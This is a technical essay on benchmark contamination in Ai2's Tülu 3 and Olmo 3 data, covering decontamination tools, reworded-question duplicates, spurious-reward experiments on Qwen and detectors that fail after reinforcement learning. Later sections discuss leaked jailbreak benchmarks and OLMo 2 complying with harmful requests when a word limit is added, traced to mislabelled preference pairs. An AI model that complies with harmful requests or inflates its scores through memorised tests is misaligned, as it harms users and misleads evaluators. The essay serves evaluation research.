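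Suppose a test problem is 40 tokens long, and a training prompt contains the same problem with one number changed, at position 21. Tokens 1 to 20 and tokens 22 to 40 are shared runs longer than eight tokens, so 39 of the 40 tokens match, and the rule flags the problem. Lambert and colleagues consider this a strength of the method because it catches maths problems that differ only in their numbers.

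Now suppose the training prompt differs at tokens 7, 14, 21, 28 and 35. The other 35 tokens are the same and in the same order, but the longest shared run is six tokens, which is too short to count as a match, so nothing matches. Even three changes can be enough to avoid detection. If they fall at tokens 8, 16 and 24, only the last 16 tokens match, which is 40% of the problem and below the limit.

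The rule can also flag a training prompt that has little in common with the benchmark question. If a 15-token coding question opens with eight stock tokens asking for a Python function, every training prompt with the same opening matches more than half of the question.

Ai2 compared only prompts, or the user's turns in a longer conversation, because developers often have a language model rewrite the answers in a dataset, so the new model may not train on the original ones. The search therefore misses test questions that appear inside an answer, for example where a user asked for practice problems and the chatbot reproduced some from a benchmark.

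Ai2 dropped every dataset that was contaminated with any of the unseen tests, whose scores it didn't look at during development. If a dataset was contaminated only with development tests, Ai2 dropped it when this did little harm to the trained model, and otherwise removed just the examples that matched a test question.

Under the 2% limit, a dataset can contain ten questions from a 500-question benchmark without being changed. The limit applies to each dataset separately, so a mix of many datasets could contain a larger share of a benchmark than any one of them does.

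### What the search found

Lambert and colleagues give a table of the public datasets that matched more than 5% of at least one benchmark. Ai2 cleaned and used the first five and left out the other four.

| Dataset | Share of the dataset removed | Share of each benchmark's questions matched |
|---|---|---|
| NuminaMath-TIR (maths problems) | 11.3% | MATH 18.2% |
| WildChat, GPT-4 conversations | 5.4% | Do-Anything-Now 54.0%, JailbreakTrigger 9.0% |
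| Evol CodeAlpaca (synthetic coding tasks) | 3.5% | HumanEval 70.7% |
| WildGuardMix (safety prompts) | 1.1% | Do-Anything-Now 39.7%, JailbreakTrigger 19.0% |
| WildJailbreak (safety prompts) | 0.7% | WildGuardTest 8.2%, HarmBench 6.3% |
| Daring-Anteater (instructions) | All | MATH 30.7% |
| ShareGPT | All | AlpacaEval 19.2%, TruthfulQA 19.1% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | All | Do-Anything-Now 90.3%, JailbreakTrigger 75.0%, AlpacaEval 46.5%, seven others from 8.9% to 18.7% |
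| OpenAssistant 2, English part | All | AlpacaEval 18.3% |

One percentage column gives the share of the training dataset that was removed, and the other gives the share of the benchmark that those examples matched. The 3.5% of Evol CodeAlpaca that was removed matched more than two-thirds of HumanEval. That 3.5% is nearly 4,000 examples, and HumanEval has only 164 problems, so there were more than 30 examples on average for each matched problem. The dataset probably contained many variants of the same tasks, though some of the matches may come from stock phrases.

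It is unclear whether Lambert and colleagues included Daring-Anteater. They name a subset of it among the datasets they included but also list it among the four they left out, and it doesn't appear in their table of training prompts.

The overlap with safety tests is larger than I would have guessed from the small amounts removed, and it needs some care to interpret.

 No: a jailbreak is often much longer than the harmful request inside it.

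Two prompts that use the same jailbreak for different requests can therefore share more than half their tokens, and the rule flags them. Training on leaked jailbreaks also doesn't always raise a safety score, because chat logs include the chatbot's original answers. If the chatbot complied with a jailbreak, a model trained on that log learns to comply too.

Two of Ai2's intermediate SFT mixes for Tülu 3 came from repeated rounds of decontamination, which Lambert and colleagues report caused small drops in scores. Leaked questions may have inflated the earlier scores, but the loss of useful maths and coding examples could also explain the drops. Removing an equal number of similar examples that match no test question would help separate the two explanations.

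### decon, the tool for Olmo 3

For Olmo 3, Ai2 wrote a new tool, decon, and used it on the midtraining and long-input data. Comparing every run of tokens in such large collections would be slow, so decon samples n-grams at regular intervals through each document and looks them up in an index of benchmark text. When it finds a match, it checks the neighbouring n-grams on both sides to see how far the copied passage extends. If the resulting contamination score exceeds a threshold, Ai2 removes the document.

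The tool is stricter than the Tülu 3 rule in some ways. It works on single documents, with no 2% allowance for a whole dataset. Ai2 also searched for every split of every benchmark in its evaluation suite, including the training questions, because it uses some training questions as extra test questions.

An example configuration in Allen Institute for AI's *Fast contamination detection for ML training data* uses five-token n-grams and a threshold of 0.8. The 40-token problem contains 36 such n-grams. After one number is changed at position 21, 31 still match, or 86%. After the light rewording, which makes five changes, 11 still match, or 31%. If the score were only this share, decon would catch the changed number and miss the light rewording, just as the Tülu 3 rule does. However, decon's score also uses answers and passages as evidence.

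The first version of Ai2's decontamination tool failed on two reading tests. It missed SQuAD v2 because of a preprocessing fault, and it handled DROP badly because DROP has short questions about long passages. The later version compares questions, answers and passages separately. It relies mainly on the question and uses the answer and passage as support when the question is short or edited. For multiple-choice tests, it compares the full text of the answers, since the labels A to D match almost anything.

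Ettinger and colleagues then measured how much the leaks affected scores by running midtraining on 100 billion tokens with and without decontamination. Scores on DROP, SQuAD and the Minerva maths test were substantially higher without decontamination. But Ai2 had removed training questions as well as test questions, including more than 60,000 from DROP, so some of the difference may come from removing legitimate training data.

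Other leaks had no such effect. Scores on a set of LeetCode programming problems were close to zero with or without decontamination. GSM8K had leaked completely, yet the model scored higher on it after decontamination. Developers of Marin, another open model, saw the same thing and attributed it to the leaked copies being formatted differently from the test. The number of leaked questions is therefore a poor measure of how much a score is inflated.

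### Reworded questions

Embeddings can help find training examples that share a test question's meaning but few of its words. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and gives similar texts similar vectors. A program can then search for training examples whose vectors are close to the test question's vector. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

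Lambert and colleagues tried comparing embeddings for Tülu 3, but returned to n-gram matching because they found it hard to tell a paraphrase from a question that merely came from the same kind of material. For example, two problems about trains leaving stations may have very similar embeddings even if they need different calculations.

Earlier work on paraphrases motivated this attempt. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, trained models on reworded test questions and reached GPT-4's level on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K. They concluded that developers should treat such rewordings as contamination and remove them. They also showed that n-gram matching can wrongly flag different multiple-choice questions that share the same options. Their experiment is an extreme case, because few ordinary datasets contain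 paraphrases of most of a benchmark. It shows how much rewordings could inflate scores, but doesn't measure how common they are in training data.

### Testing the detectors on Olmo 3

Because Olmo 3's training data is public, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) were able to search it for "semantic duplicates" of benchmark questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, they searched all the post-training data for Olmo 3 Instruct and a 1% sample of the pretraining and midtraining data. They count a training example as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question. A harder problem that includes the test question counts, even if the two share no wording.

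For each test question, they took up to 100 close matches from each of five datasets and asked a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to judge whether each pair was a duplicate. The results confirm the difficulty Lambert and colleagues had with embeddings. Hardly any pairs with a similarity below 0.35 were duplicates, and even above 0.8 only 60 to 85% were. Any fixed cut-off would therefore miss real duplicates, remove examples that aren't duplicates, or both.

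They found at least one duplicate for every question in MBPP, a test of basic Python, and for 76% of the problems in a CodeForces set of competitive programming tasks. The MBPP result is less alarming than it sounds. One question, for example, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which any large collection of Python code will contain.

Spiesberger and colleagues call both figures lower bounds because their judge missed some duplicates in a sample of 190 pairs that they labelled by hand. The CodeForces figure may not be a lower bound, because the judge could also have accepted false duplicates. Each problem has up to 500 candidates, so wrongly accepting just 1% of them would produce up to about five false duplicates per problem, and the sample is too small to rule out such a rate. However, a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, rechecked the flagged pairs, which should have removed many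 mistakes.

They then ran several standard filters on the confirmed duplicates to see how many each would remove.

| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's, which looks for shared 50-character strings | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3's, which looks for shared 13-token runs | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's | 0.78% | 0.04% |
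| All the filters they tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

Spiesberger and colleagues tested their own reproductions of the published methods. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the filters, because Ai2 had already cleaned the midtraining data with decon, and the remaining duplicates were ones n-gram matching had missed. The figures therefore measure how little a second pass would catch, and they probably understate what the same filters remove from raw data. Still, n-gram filters leave most duplicates of this kind in place.

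A language model can do the filtering instead. Spiesberger and colleagues trained two smaller models on the judge's labels. The CodeForces model found 84% of the duplicates in a held-out set and wrongly flagged 3 of 384 other pairs. A quarter of that set were duplicates, far more than in real data. If only 1 pair in 100 were a duplicate, nearly half of the model's flags would be wrong at the same error rates. That may be acceptable for a developer with examples to spare. Compute shouldn't be a barrier to the embedding step, at least for post-training. Embedding about 260 GB of text took two days on eight GPUs, and Olmo 3 Instruct's post-training data comes to less than 5 GB.

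### Do reworded questions raise scores?

To find out how duplicates affect a model, Spiesberger and colleagues finetuned Olmo 3 Instruct on copies of half a benchmark and tested it on both halves. They did this with MBPP, the ZebraLogic puzzles and MuSR (a set of murder mysteries). Where the table gives two scores, the first is for the half the model trained on and the second is for the other half.

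| Finetuning data | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 36.9 | 46.4 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 / 87.3 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 |
| Reworded copies | 85.8 / 86.2 | 39.2 / 36.2 | 55.1 / 53.6 |
| Similar examples that aren't duplicates | 68.6 | 22.9 | 48.8 |

The model improved by about 20 points on MuSR mysteries it had not been trained on. It couldn't have memorized those answers, so it must have learned something about how MuSR's mysteries work. Its score on True Detective, another set of mysteries, stayed flat. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalization, meaning a gain that extends to the rest of a benchmark but not to related ones. The evidence that the gain doesn't extend to related benchmarks is weak. Olmo 3 scores barely above chance on True Detective, so a real improvement might not show up in its score.

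Results differed on the other benchmarks. Rewording had almost no effect on ZebraLogic. Rewording MBPP questions also raised the score on HumanEval, a separate coding test, from 55.3 to 67.0, which looks more like learning to program.

In a further experiment with less contamination, Spiesberger and colleagues replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary SFT examples with reworded MuSR questions, four for each of 125 test questions. After ten passes over the data, three models from the Olmo and Qwen families scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half of the test questions than the same models trained on clean data. Olmo 3 showed no difference after five passes, and part of its later gap arose because the model trained on clean data got worse.

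They call this dose the natural rate, but they estimated it from MBPP, whose questions are unusually common in training data. They found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data. Ten passes is also a lot compared with the two in Tülu 3's SFT. The experiment shows that a modest number of reworded questions can inflate a score by 10 points, but it doesn't show that Olmo 3's published scores are inflated by that much.

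These results also suggest that a model can make gains specific to a benchmark even after every test question is removed from its training data, since practice on half of MuSR raised the score on the other half so much. Training on a benchmark's official training questions could have the same effect. Developers do this routinely, as Ai2 did with GSM8K and MATH in Tülu 3's reinforcement learning, and it is not usually considered contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a related benchmark next to each target to show whether the gain carries over. Ai2's unseen tests serve a similar purpose.

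### Exact copies that got through

The search also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test in Olmo 3 Instruct's reinforcement learning data, including 70% or more of the larger puzzles. N-gram matching is good at finding exact copies, so the most likely explanation is a simple mistake, such as a benchmark missing from the list or a formatting problem like the one that made decon miss SQuAD.

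The 7B Instruct model's ZebraLogic score rose from 18 after SFT to 28.4 after DPO and 32.9 after reinforcement learning. The DPO data contained no copies of the test questions, so the 10.4-point rise at that stage has another cause. Spiesberger and colleagues think the 4.5-point rise during reinforcement learning probably came from training on copies of the test questions, but nobody has repeated the run without them to check.

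Ai2 has since fixed the error. Outsiders could find it only because the data was public. They can't search the training data for GPT-4 or Claude in the same way, so the error isn't evidence that Olmo 3 is more contaminated than closed models. The search didn't cover the separate datasets for Olmo 3 Think, whose ZebraLogic score also rose during reinforcement learning. Those datasets are also public, so anyone can run the same check on them.

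## Can benchmark gains be trusted when the base model's data is secret?

Removing benchmark questions from post-training data doesn't help if they were also in the base model's pretraining data. Reinforcement learning could then raise a maths score by making the model more likely to recall memorized answers, without making it any better at maths. Tülu 3 started from Llama and Rufus-Air from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, and outsiders can't search either base model's pretraining data. Ettinger and colleagues point out that the leading open RLVR methods all start from open-weight models whose developers haven't revealed their pretraining or midtraining data.

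Many of those methods use Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Two studies looked at why these models improve so easily. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained them with rewards that had little or nothing to do with the right answer. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, checked whether the models had memorized the tests.

### Gains from a coin toss

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths-specialised model, with GRPO, the basis of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. In each run, they drew questions from the same dataset but changed the reward rule. For the wrong-answer reward, they kept only the questions on which the model's most common answer was wrong. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH.

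| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model gave most often before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer that the model tended to give | 24.1 |
| Nothing in the response (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

The coin toss carries no information about maths, yet it produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards.

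Shao and colleagues then repeated the experiment on eight more models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved when rewarded for wrong answers. The Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed flat or got worse when rewarded randomly or for wrong answers. When the team reran two published methods that need very few or no correct answers, both clearly improved Qwen but often did not improve other models. If a new training method has been tested only on Qwen, its gains may therefore come from the model.

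Random rewards have a consistent effect because of clipping, the limit on how far one update can move a token's probability. Without clipping, random rewards should raise and lower an answer's probability equally often, because GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group.

If the limits are 20%, only negative rewards still affect a token's probability once it has risen by more than 20%, and only positive rewards do once it has fallen by more than 20%. With random rewards, clipping therefore pulls each probability back towards its starting value.

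In Wu and colleagues' first example, a token that starts at a probability of 0.5 meets a downward pull above 0.6 and an upward pull below 0.4, and the two roughly balance. In their second, the token starts at 0.85. Its upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the upward pull remains. Over many updates, tokens that were already very likely become even more likely.

When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, although single runs still rose or fell by chance. They left the exact mechanism open in the first version of their paper, from June 2025, but gave clipping as the explanation in the February 2026 revision. Both teams accept this explanation but disagree about what the training amplifies.

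### Memorized answers

Wu and colleagues tested for memorized questions by giving models the first part of a benchmark problem and letting them continue. One MATH-500 problem begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question from those words alone, asking when 2^24 is a perfect *n*th power, and solved it correctly. Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question.

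The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a question exactly after seeing the first 60% of it.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC (83 competition problems) | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. No model completed any question from the two newest tests, which came out after the Qwen2.5 models. This pattern is hard to explain unless the older questions were in Qwen's training data.

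A model shown enough of a maths question can sometimes guess the end without having memorized it. With 80% of the question visible, all three models exactly completed 10% or more of AIME 2025, which they can't have memorized.

Having a question in memory doesn't prove that random rewards work by drawing it out. Wu and colleagues tested this with RandomCalculation, a set of arithmetic problems that a program generates from random numbers and operations. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of a given length and tested it on 300 others. The answers often have many decimal places, so an all-or-nothing reward would rarely be positive. For the correct-reward runs they used a graded one instead:

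reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|*a* − *b*|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|*a* − *b*| / |*b*|, 1)

Here *a* is the model's answer and *b* is the true answer. The published formula adds a tiny constant to |*b*| to avoid division by zero. If the true answer is 100 and the model writes 100.5, it loses 0.25 for the absolute error and 0.0025 for the relative error, so it scores about 0.75.

With this reward, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step problems, which faded on ten-step ones. Rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones quickly ruined performance.

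Wu and colleagues conclude that data contamination, rather than Qwen's strength at maths, explains the gains on MATH-500, but their experiment does not establish this. RandomCalculation is new, but it also differs from MATH-500 in testing long decimal arithmetic, where a habit that helps with word problems or geometry may be useless. Random rewards could fail on it because there are no memorized answers to draw out, or because there is no useful habit to strengthen.

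Comparing two years of AIME is closer to a fair test, since the questions are of the same kind. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, every reward except the correct one changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. This is what we would expect from memorization, but each exam has only 30 questions, so a 10-point gain is about three questions.

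### Existing habits

Shao and colleagues favour a different explanation, that training reinforces a useful method the model already uses. Before any reinforcement learning, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers on MATH-500 included Python code. The model could not run the code, so it predicted the output itself. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for answers without code, but only 28.0% fits the overall score.) During training with random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to as much as 95.6%.

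They also changed this habit directly. Making the model start each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. When they rewarded the model for avoiding Python as well as for using the right format, the gain from the format reward disappeared. But the gain from rewarding wrong answers remained on MATH-500, so code can't be the whole explanation. They suggest that training may also strengthen other habits, such as repeating itself less.

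Qwen2.5-Math-7B often still gets a benchmark question right after someone changes the numbers, which a memorized answer couldn't explain. But when Shao and colleagues retold such questions with a different story, the model stopped using code, so its habit of using code may depend on the benchmarks' familiar wording. Wu and colleagues also saw Python in some of Qwen's correct answers to truncated questions, so asking for Python might help the model recall a solution it has seen.

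Later papers haven't settled the matter. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that unhelpful rewards can benefit Llama too, but only on two of the task types it covers, which suggests that a model's existing strengths matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) studies random rewards on training data that its authors believe Qwen2.5-Math had not seen. They base this on a list of sources published by Qwen's developers, which outsiders can't check for completeness. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) claims to find the layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall. Its tests treat any question that the model gets right only after training as leaked. This assumes part of what the paper sets out to show, because the model could also have improved by using a better method.

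Some of the gain may come from an unfairly low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model should at least beat what it could already do with ordinary prompting before anyone credits reinforcement learning with better reasoning. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models score much worse on MATH-500 when the question comes in the official chat format. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent improvement only recovered the score the base model already reached without that format.

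Memory and habit probably both contribute. The difference matters to someone who wants to use the model, because a good habit, unlike a memorized answer, may help with new questions. It matters less for judging a training recipe, since in either case the recipe didn't teach the skill the score seems to show.

In Tülu 3, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 18 points higher on MATH than Llama 3.1 8B after training on the same SFT mix. Some of that gap may come from memorization, since Qwen can complete over a fifth of MATH-500 from partial questions. Tülu 3's gains from RLVR are less suspect because its base model, Llama, shows few signs of having memorized the test and gains little from random rewards.

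### The random-reward control on Olmo 3

Olmo 3 RL-Zero lets researchers run reinforcement learning experiments on a base model whose training data they can search. Ai2 filtered the RL-Zero maths prompts to remove overlap with the pretraining data and the tests. It also chose a simple prompt format that suited the base model and removed special formatting from the test questions. These two formatting choices make an artificially low starting score less likely.

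With correct rewards, the 7B model's scores on AIME 2024 and 2025 rose sharply in the first few hundred steps and slowly after that. Ettinger and colleagues then trained the same base model with random rewards, following Shao and colleagues' procedure. Scores on every benchmark they tested stayed flat or fell.

The model improved only when the reward depended on its answers, which rules out the explanation that any reward would have produced the RL-Zero gains. OlmoRL also clips its updates, so the mechanism that helped Qwen was available here too.

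The result is weaker evidence that Ettinger and colleagues successfully removed test questions from the training data, although they also treat it as evidence of this. Llama 3.1 8B didn't gain from random rewards either, and outsiders don't know what its pretraining data contains. A model may also have memorised a leaked question too weakly for random rewards to strengthen the memory, since clipping favours only tokens that are already very likely. A complete leak of GSM8K during midtraining didn't raise Olmo 3's score on it.

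A positive control would make the result more informative. Researchers could add a known set of test questions to Olmo 3's midtraining data, repeat that stage on a small scale, and see how many copies it takes before random rewards raise the score. If even heavy contamination had no effect, the flat curves would be weak evidence about whether test questions had leaked. Outsiders can do this with Olmo 3, though not with Qwen, because Ai2 released the data and a checkpoint from before midtraining.

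The random-reward run is still a useful check on a training method when the base model's data is secret. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends it as a routine diagnostic, along with testing on several model families.

### Looking for traces in the weights

Outsiders who can't search the training data can look for signs of it in the model. Most statistical tests for contamination rely on a model's tendency to assign higher probability to text it has trained on. A simple test computes the model's average loss on each benchmark question and flags questions with unusually low loss.

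Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, checked whether contamination detectors still work after reinforcement learning. They finetuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on data that included half the questions from each of six benchmarks, with worked answers from a stronger model. They then tested how well ten detectors could tell the leaked half from the clean half, scoring each by how often it would rank a random leaked question above a random clean one. A score of 50% is no better than guessing.

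After SFT, the best detector scored 89.1% and the simple loss test 75.5%. A short run of GRPO on clean data lowered these scores to 80.1% and 61.3%. After 156 steps, the loss test and two similar ones were close to guessing. The best detector assumes access to the distribution of the training data, which outsiders lack when the data is secret.

The contaminated model kept its inflated scores after GRPO. Wang and colleagues report a lead of 7.1 points, but over a clean model that had no reinforcement learning. Over a clean model with the same GRPO training, the lead is 5.0 points, which is still large. Further SFT on clean data didn't hide the leak, so more training alone doesn't explain why GRPO did. Clipping again accounts for most of the effect. When Wang and colleagues removed it from GRPO, the loss test still scored 73.3%.

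Leaks were even harder to detect when they came at the end of training. Wang and colleagues finetuned finished reasoning models on half of each benchmark's questions, with worked solutions. One 8B model's average score rose from 48.4 to 60.1, yet almost every detector scored near 50%. The model had also become more confident on the unseen half of each benchmark, so the two halves looked alike. Spiesberger and colleagues found a similar effect in Olmo 3, where training on half of MuSR raised scores just as much on the other half.

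Leaks during reinforcement learning leave different traces, because the model trains on its own answers to the question and not on a fixed text. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) finds that older detectors do little better than guessing in this case. It proposes Self-Critique, which uses the fact that reinforcement learning narrows a model's range of likely outputs, and reports improvements of up to 30%. In Wang and colleagues' short runs, adding test questions to the reinforcement learning data of a clean Qwen model didn't raise its scores, so the leaked ZebraLogic puzzles may not explain Olmo 3 Instruct's gain at that stage.

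Wang and colleagues planted their leaks during SFT, so they didn't measure how well reinforcement learning hides a leak from pretraining. If the developer has released the base model, an outsider can avoid the problem by testing the base model directly, as Wu and colleagues did with truncated questions. But developers don't always release the base model, and Alibaba, for example, released Qwen3 32B without it.

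### New and private tests

Questions written after a model's release can't be in its training data. Testing the model on them is the most convincing check for a closed model, and it needs no access to the weights. But the same questions may not be a clean test for later models. AIME 2025 was clean for Qwen2.5, but any model trained in 2026 may have seen it. New questions may also be harder than old ones, so a lower score on them doesn't prove that the old score was inflated. Comparing several models helps, because a model whose score drops much further than its peers' on the new test probably had an advantage on the old one.

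A program that generates questions, like the one behind RandomCalculation, provides an endless supply, but only for skills that a simple program can test.

A private test set can stay out of training data for longer if its keepers never publish the questions. They can run an open-weight model on their own machines, but if a model is available only through its developer's API, they have to send the developer the questions each time they test it and trust the developer not to train on them. Readers can't check the questions for errors or bias, so they have to trust the keepers.

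### Safety scores

A refusal benchmark can overstate safety in the same way if its prompts are in the training data. Suppose the pretraining data contains well-known jailbreaks, together with articles that identify them as attacks or examples of chatbots refusing them. The model may learn to recognise those prompts, and post-training may strengthen the refusals. It would then score well on the benchmark but still comply with a new jailbreak that asks for the same thing.

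This is an inference from the maths results. A leaked jailbreak may also come with a harmful answer, as can happen with chat logs in post-training data, and that could lower the safety score instead of raising it.

The risk of contamination is greatest for tests made from public jailbreaks, such as Do-Anything-Now. Ai2 removed prompts that matched the tests from Tülu 3's post-training data, but neither Ai2 nor outsiders can check Llama's pretraining data for them. Both can still give the Llama base model the first 60% of each jailbreak and see whether it writes the rest. They can also write new jailbreaks of similar difficulty and compare refusal rates on the old and new ones.

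The work on random rewards suggests another way to check what caused Olmo 3.1 Think's safety gain. The model's safety average rose by almost 15 points during a longer run of reinforcement learning that had no separate safety task. The judge's preferences may explain this, but the training may also have strengthened an existing tendency to refuse. The second explanation seems less likely for Do-Anything-Now, where the model rarely refused at the start. Repeating part of the run with random rewards would help to separate the two explanations. If refusals still increased, the gain wouldn't depend on what the judge rewarded.

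## Can an unwanted behaviour be traced to the examples that taught it?

Data attribution means estimating which training examples caused a behaviour. Tülu 3's safety scores fell during DPO, perhaps because GPT-4o, which rated the responses, sometimes rated a harmful answer above a refusal. Two studies from Goodfire, a company that develops tools for examining the inside of neural networks, tested explanations of this kind on Ai2's models and data. In both studies, the researchers found preference pairs that reward compliance with harmful requests, then changed the training and ran DPO again to see whether the behaviour changed.

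### Harmful requests with a word limit

The first study concerns OLMo 2 7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3. Ai2 built the model's preference data much as it had for Tülu 3, with responses from a pool of 20 models and GPT-4o as the judge.

Xiao and Aranguri (2026) report in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* that DPO made the model comply with some harmful requests it had refused after SFT, when the user added a harmless instruction about the form of the answer, such as a limit of 50 words. They call this instruction a distractor. Adding the word limit to one harmful request raised the DPO model's compliance rate from 0% to 95%.

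The average effect is much smaller. Xiao and Aranguri took 120 harmful requests with distractors from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations, and sampled 100 responses to each. GPT-5-mini classified 7.63% of the DPO model's responses as harmful. The rate was near zero for the SFT checkpoint and low for the DPO model without the distractors. For the 32B version of OLMo 2, it was 25% with distractors.

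Standard safety tests can easily miss this behaviour because they usually present a harmful request by itself, while real users often add word limits. The behaviour is also a good test for attribution methods because nobody trained it into the model deliberately. Researchers often test such methods on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known unwanted behaviour. Such narrow training can leave unusually strong traces inside the model, which makes the behaviour too easy to find.

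### How a probe ranks preference pairs

As a model reads text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Complying and refusing tend to shift these numbers in different directions. A probe is a direction researchers use to detect such a difference.

To build theirs, Xiao and Aranguri had xAI's Grok write 8,000 harmful requests, then searched for those that drew harmful answers only after DPO and only with a distractor. They found 150. For each prompt *p*, they took a harmful response *r*₁ from the DPO model and a harmless response *r*₀ from the SFT model. They fed both through the SFT checkpoint and subtracted one set of activations from the other:

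*v*_behaviour = *a*(*p*, *r*₁) − *a*(*p*, *r*₀)

Here *a* is the average activation over the response's tokens, at layer 20 of the model. The probe is the average of the 150 differences. Every preference pair gets a vector in the same way, from its chosen response *y_c* and rejected response *y_r*:

*v*_pair = *a*(*p*, *y_c*) − *a*(*p*, *y_r*)

DPO pushes the model towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one, so this vector approximates the direction of the push. A pair's score is the cosine similarity between its vector and the probe. Pairs with high scores push the model towards the unwanted behaviour, and pairs with negative scores push it away from that behaviour. Scores in the OLMo 2 data range from −0.63 to 0.59.

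Xiao and Aranguri checked the probe by adding it, at double strength, to the SFT model's activations. The share of harmful responses to requests with distractors rose from 0% to 29%, while responses to the same requests without distractors barely changed.

In most of the top-ranked pairs, a harmful or explicit prompt gives detailed instructions about tone or format, the chosen response complies, and the rejected one refuses. The lowest-ranked pairs have the opposite pattern. Xiao and Aranguri describe the top pairs as mislabelled, but some of the labels are debatable. One of the five highest-ranked prompts asks for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. In one of the five lowest-ranked pairs, the chosen response declines to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme, a refusal many people would call excessive.

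### Removing pairs and swapping labels

A high score shows only that two directions are similar. To test whether the highest-scoring pairs caused the behaviour, Xiao and Aranguri removed them and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint. In other runs, they kept these pairs but swapped the chosen and rejected responses.

They compared the probe with two other ranking methods. The first ranked each training pair by the difference between GPT-5-mini's toxicity ratings for its two responses. The second adapted LESS, a published method that compares gradients. An example's gradient describes how a small change to each weight would change the loss on that example. LESS ranks a training pair highly if its gradient points the same way as the gradients from known examples of the behaviour.

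The table shows the percentage of harmful responses after each change. Without any change, it is 7.63%.

| Ranking method | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Swap 3,000 | Swap 12,000 | Swap 30,000 | Cost of ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 | None |
| Probe | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 | $30 |
| Gradients (LESS) | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 | $320 |
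| GPT-5-mini | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 | $500 |

Removing the 30,000 pairs that the probe ranked highest, about 8% of the data, cut harmful responses by 63%. Swapping the labels on those pairs instead cut harmful responses by 78%. Removing random pairs did little, so the choice of pairs matters. But swapping the labels on 30,000 random pairs also cut harmful responses, by 35%, so some of the 78% reduction probably doesn't depend on which pairs were chosen.

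It is less clear that the probe is the best of the three methods. Both alternatives do better when only 3,000 pairs are removed, and the gradient method does much better when 12,000 are swapped. When 30,000 are removed, the probe leads GPT-5-mini by 0.75 points, but the three runs with random removals differ by up to 1.5 points, so the probe's lead could be due to chance. The published confidence intervals don't rule this out, because they cover variation between test prompts, not between training runs.

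The cost comparison also favours the probe by leaving out the cost of building it. Xiao and Aranguri generated 100 responses to each of the 8,000 requests from each of two checkpoints, with and without a distractor, which left GPT-5-mini with 3.2 million responses to score. Ranking the whole dataset with GPT-5-mini cost $500 for about 757,000 responses. At the same price per response, scoring 3.2 million would cost about $2,100. The gradient method needs the same 150 examples as the probe, but the GPT-5-mini ranking needs none. The probe is therefore cheap for a developer who already has good examples of the behaviour, but perhaps not for one who has to find them first.

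Removing the probe's 30,000 pairs did no measurable harm to mathematics or instruction following, though the model refused slightly more of the harmless prompts in XSTest (9.2%, compared with 6.8%). Swapping labels did more harm, lowering the GSM8K score from 72.5 to 68.2 and raising refusals of harmless prompts to 11.2%. Random swaps lowered GSM8K almost as much, to 68.5, so that drop seems to come from how many labels were reversed rather than which ones.

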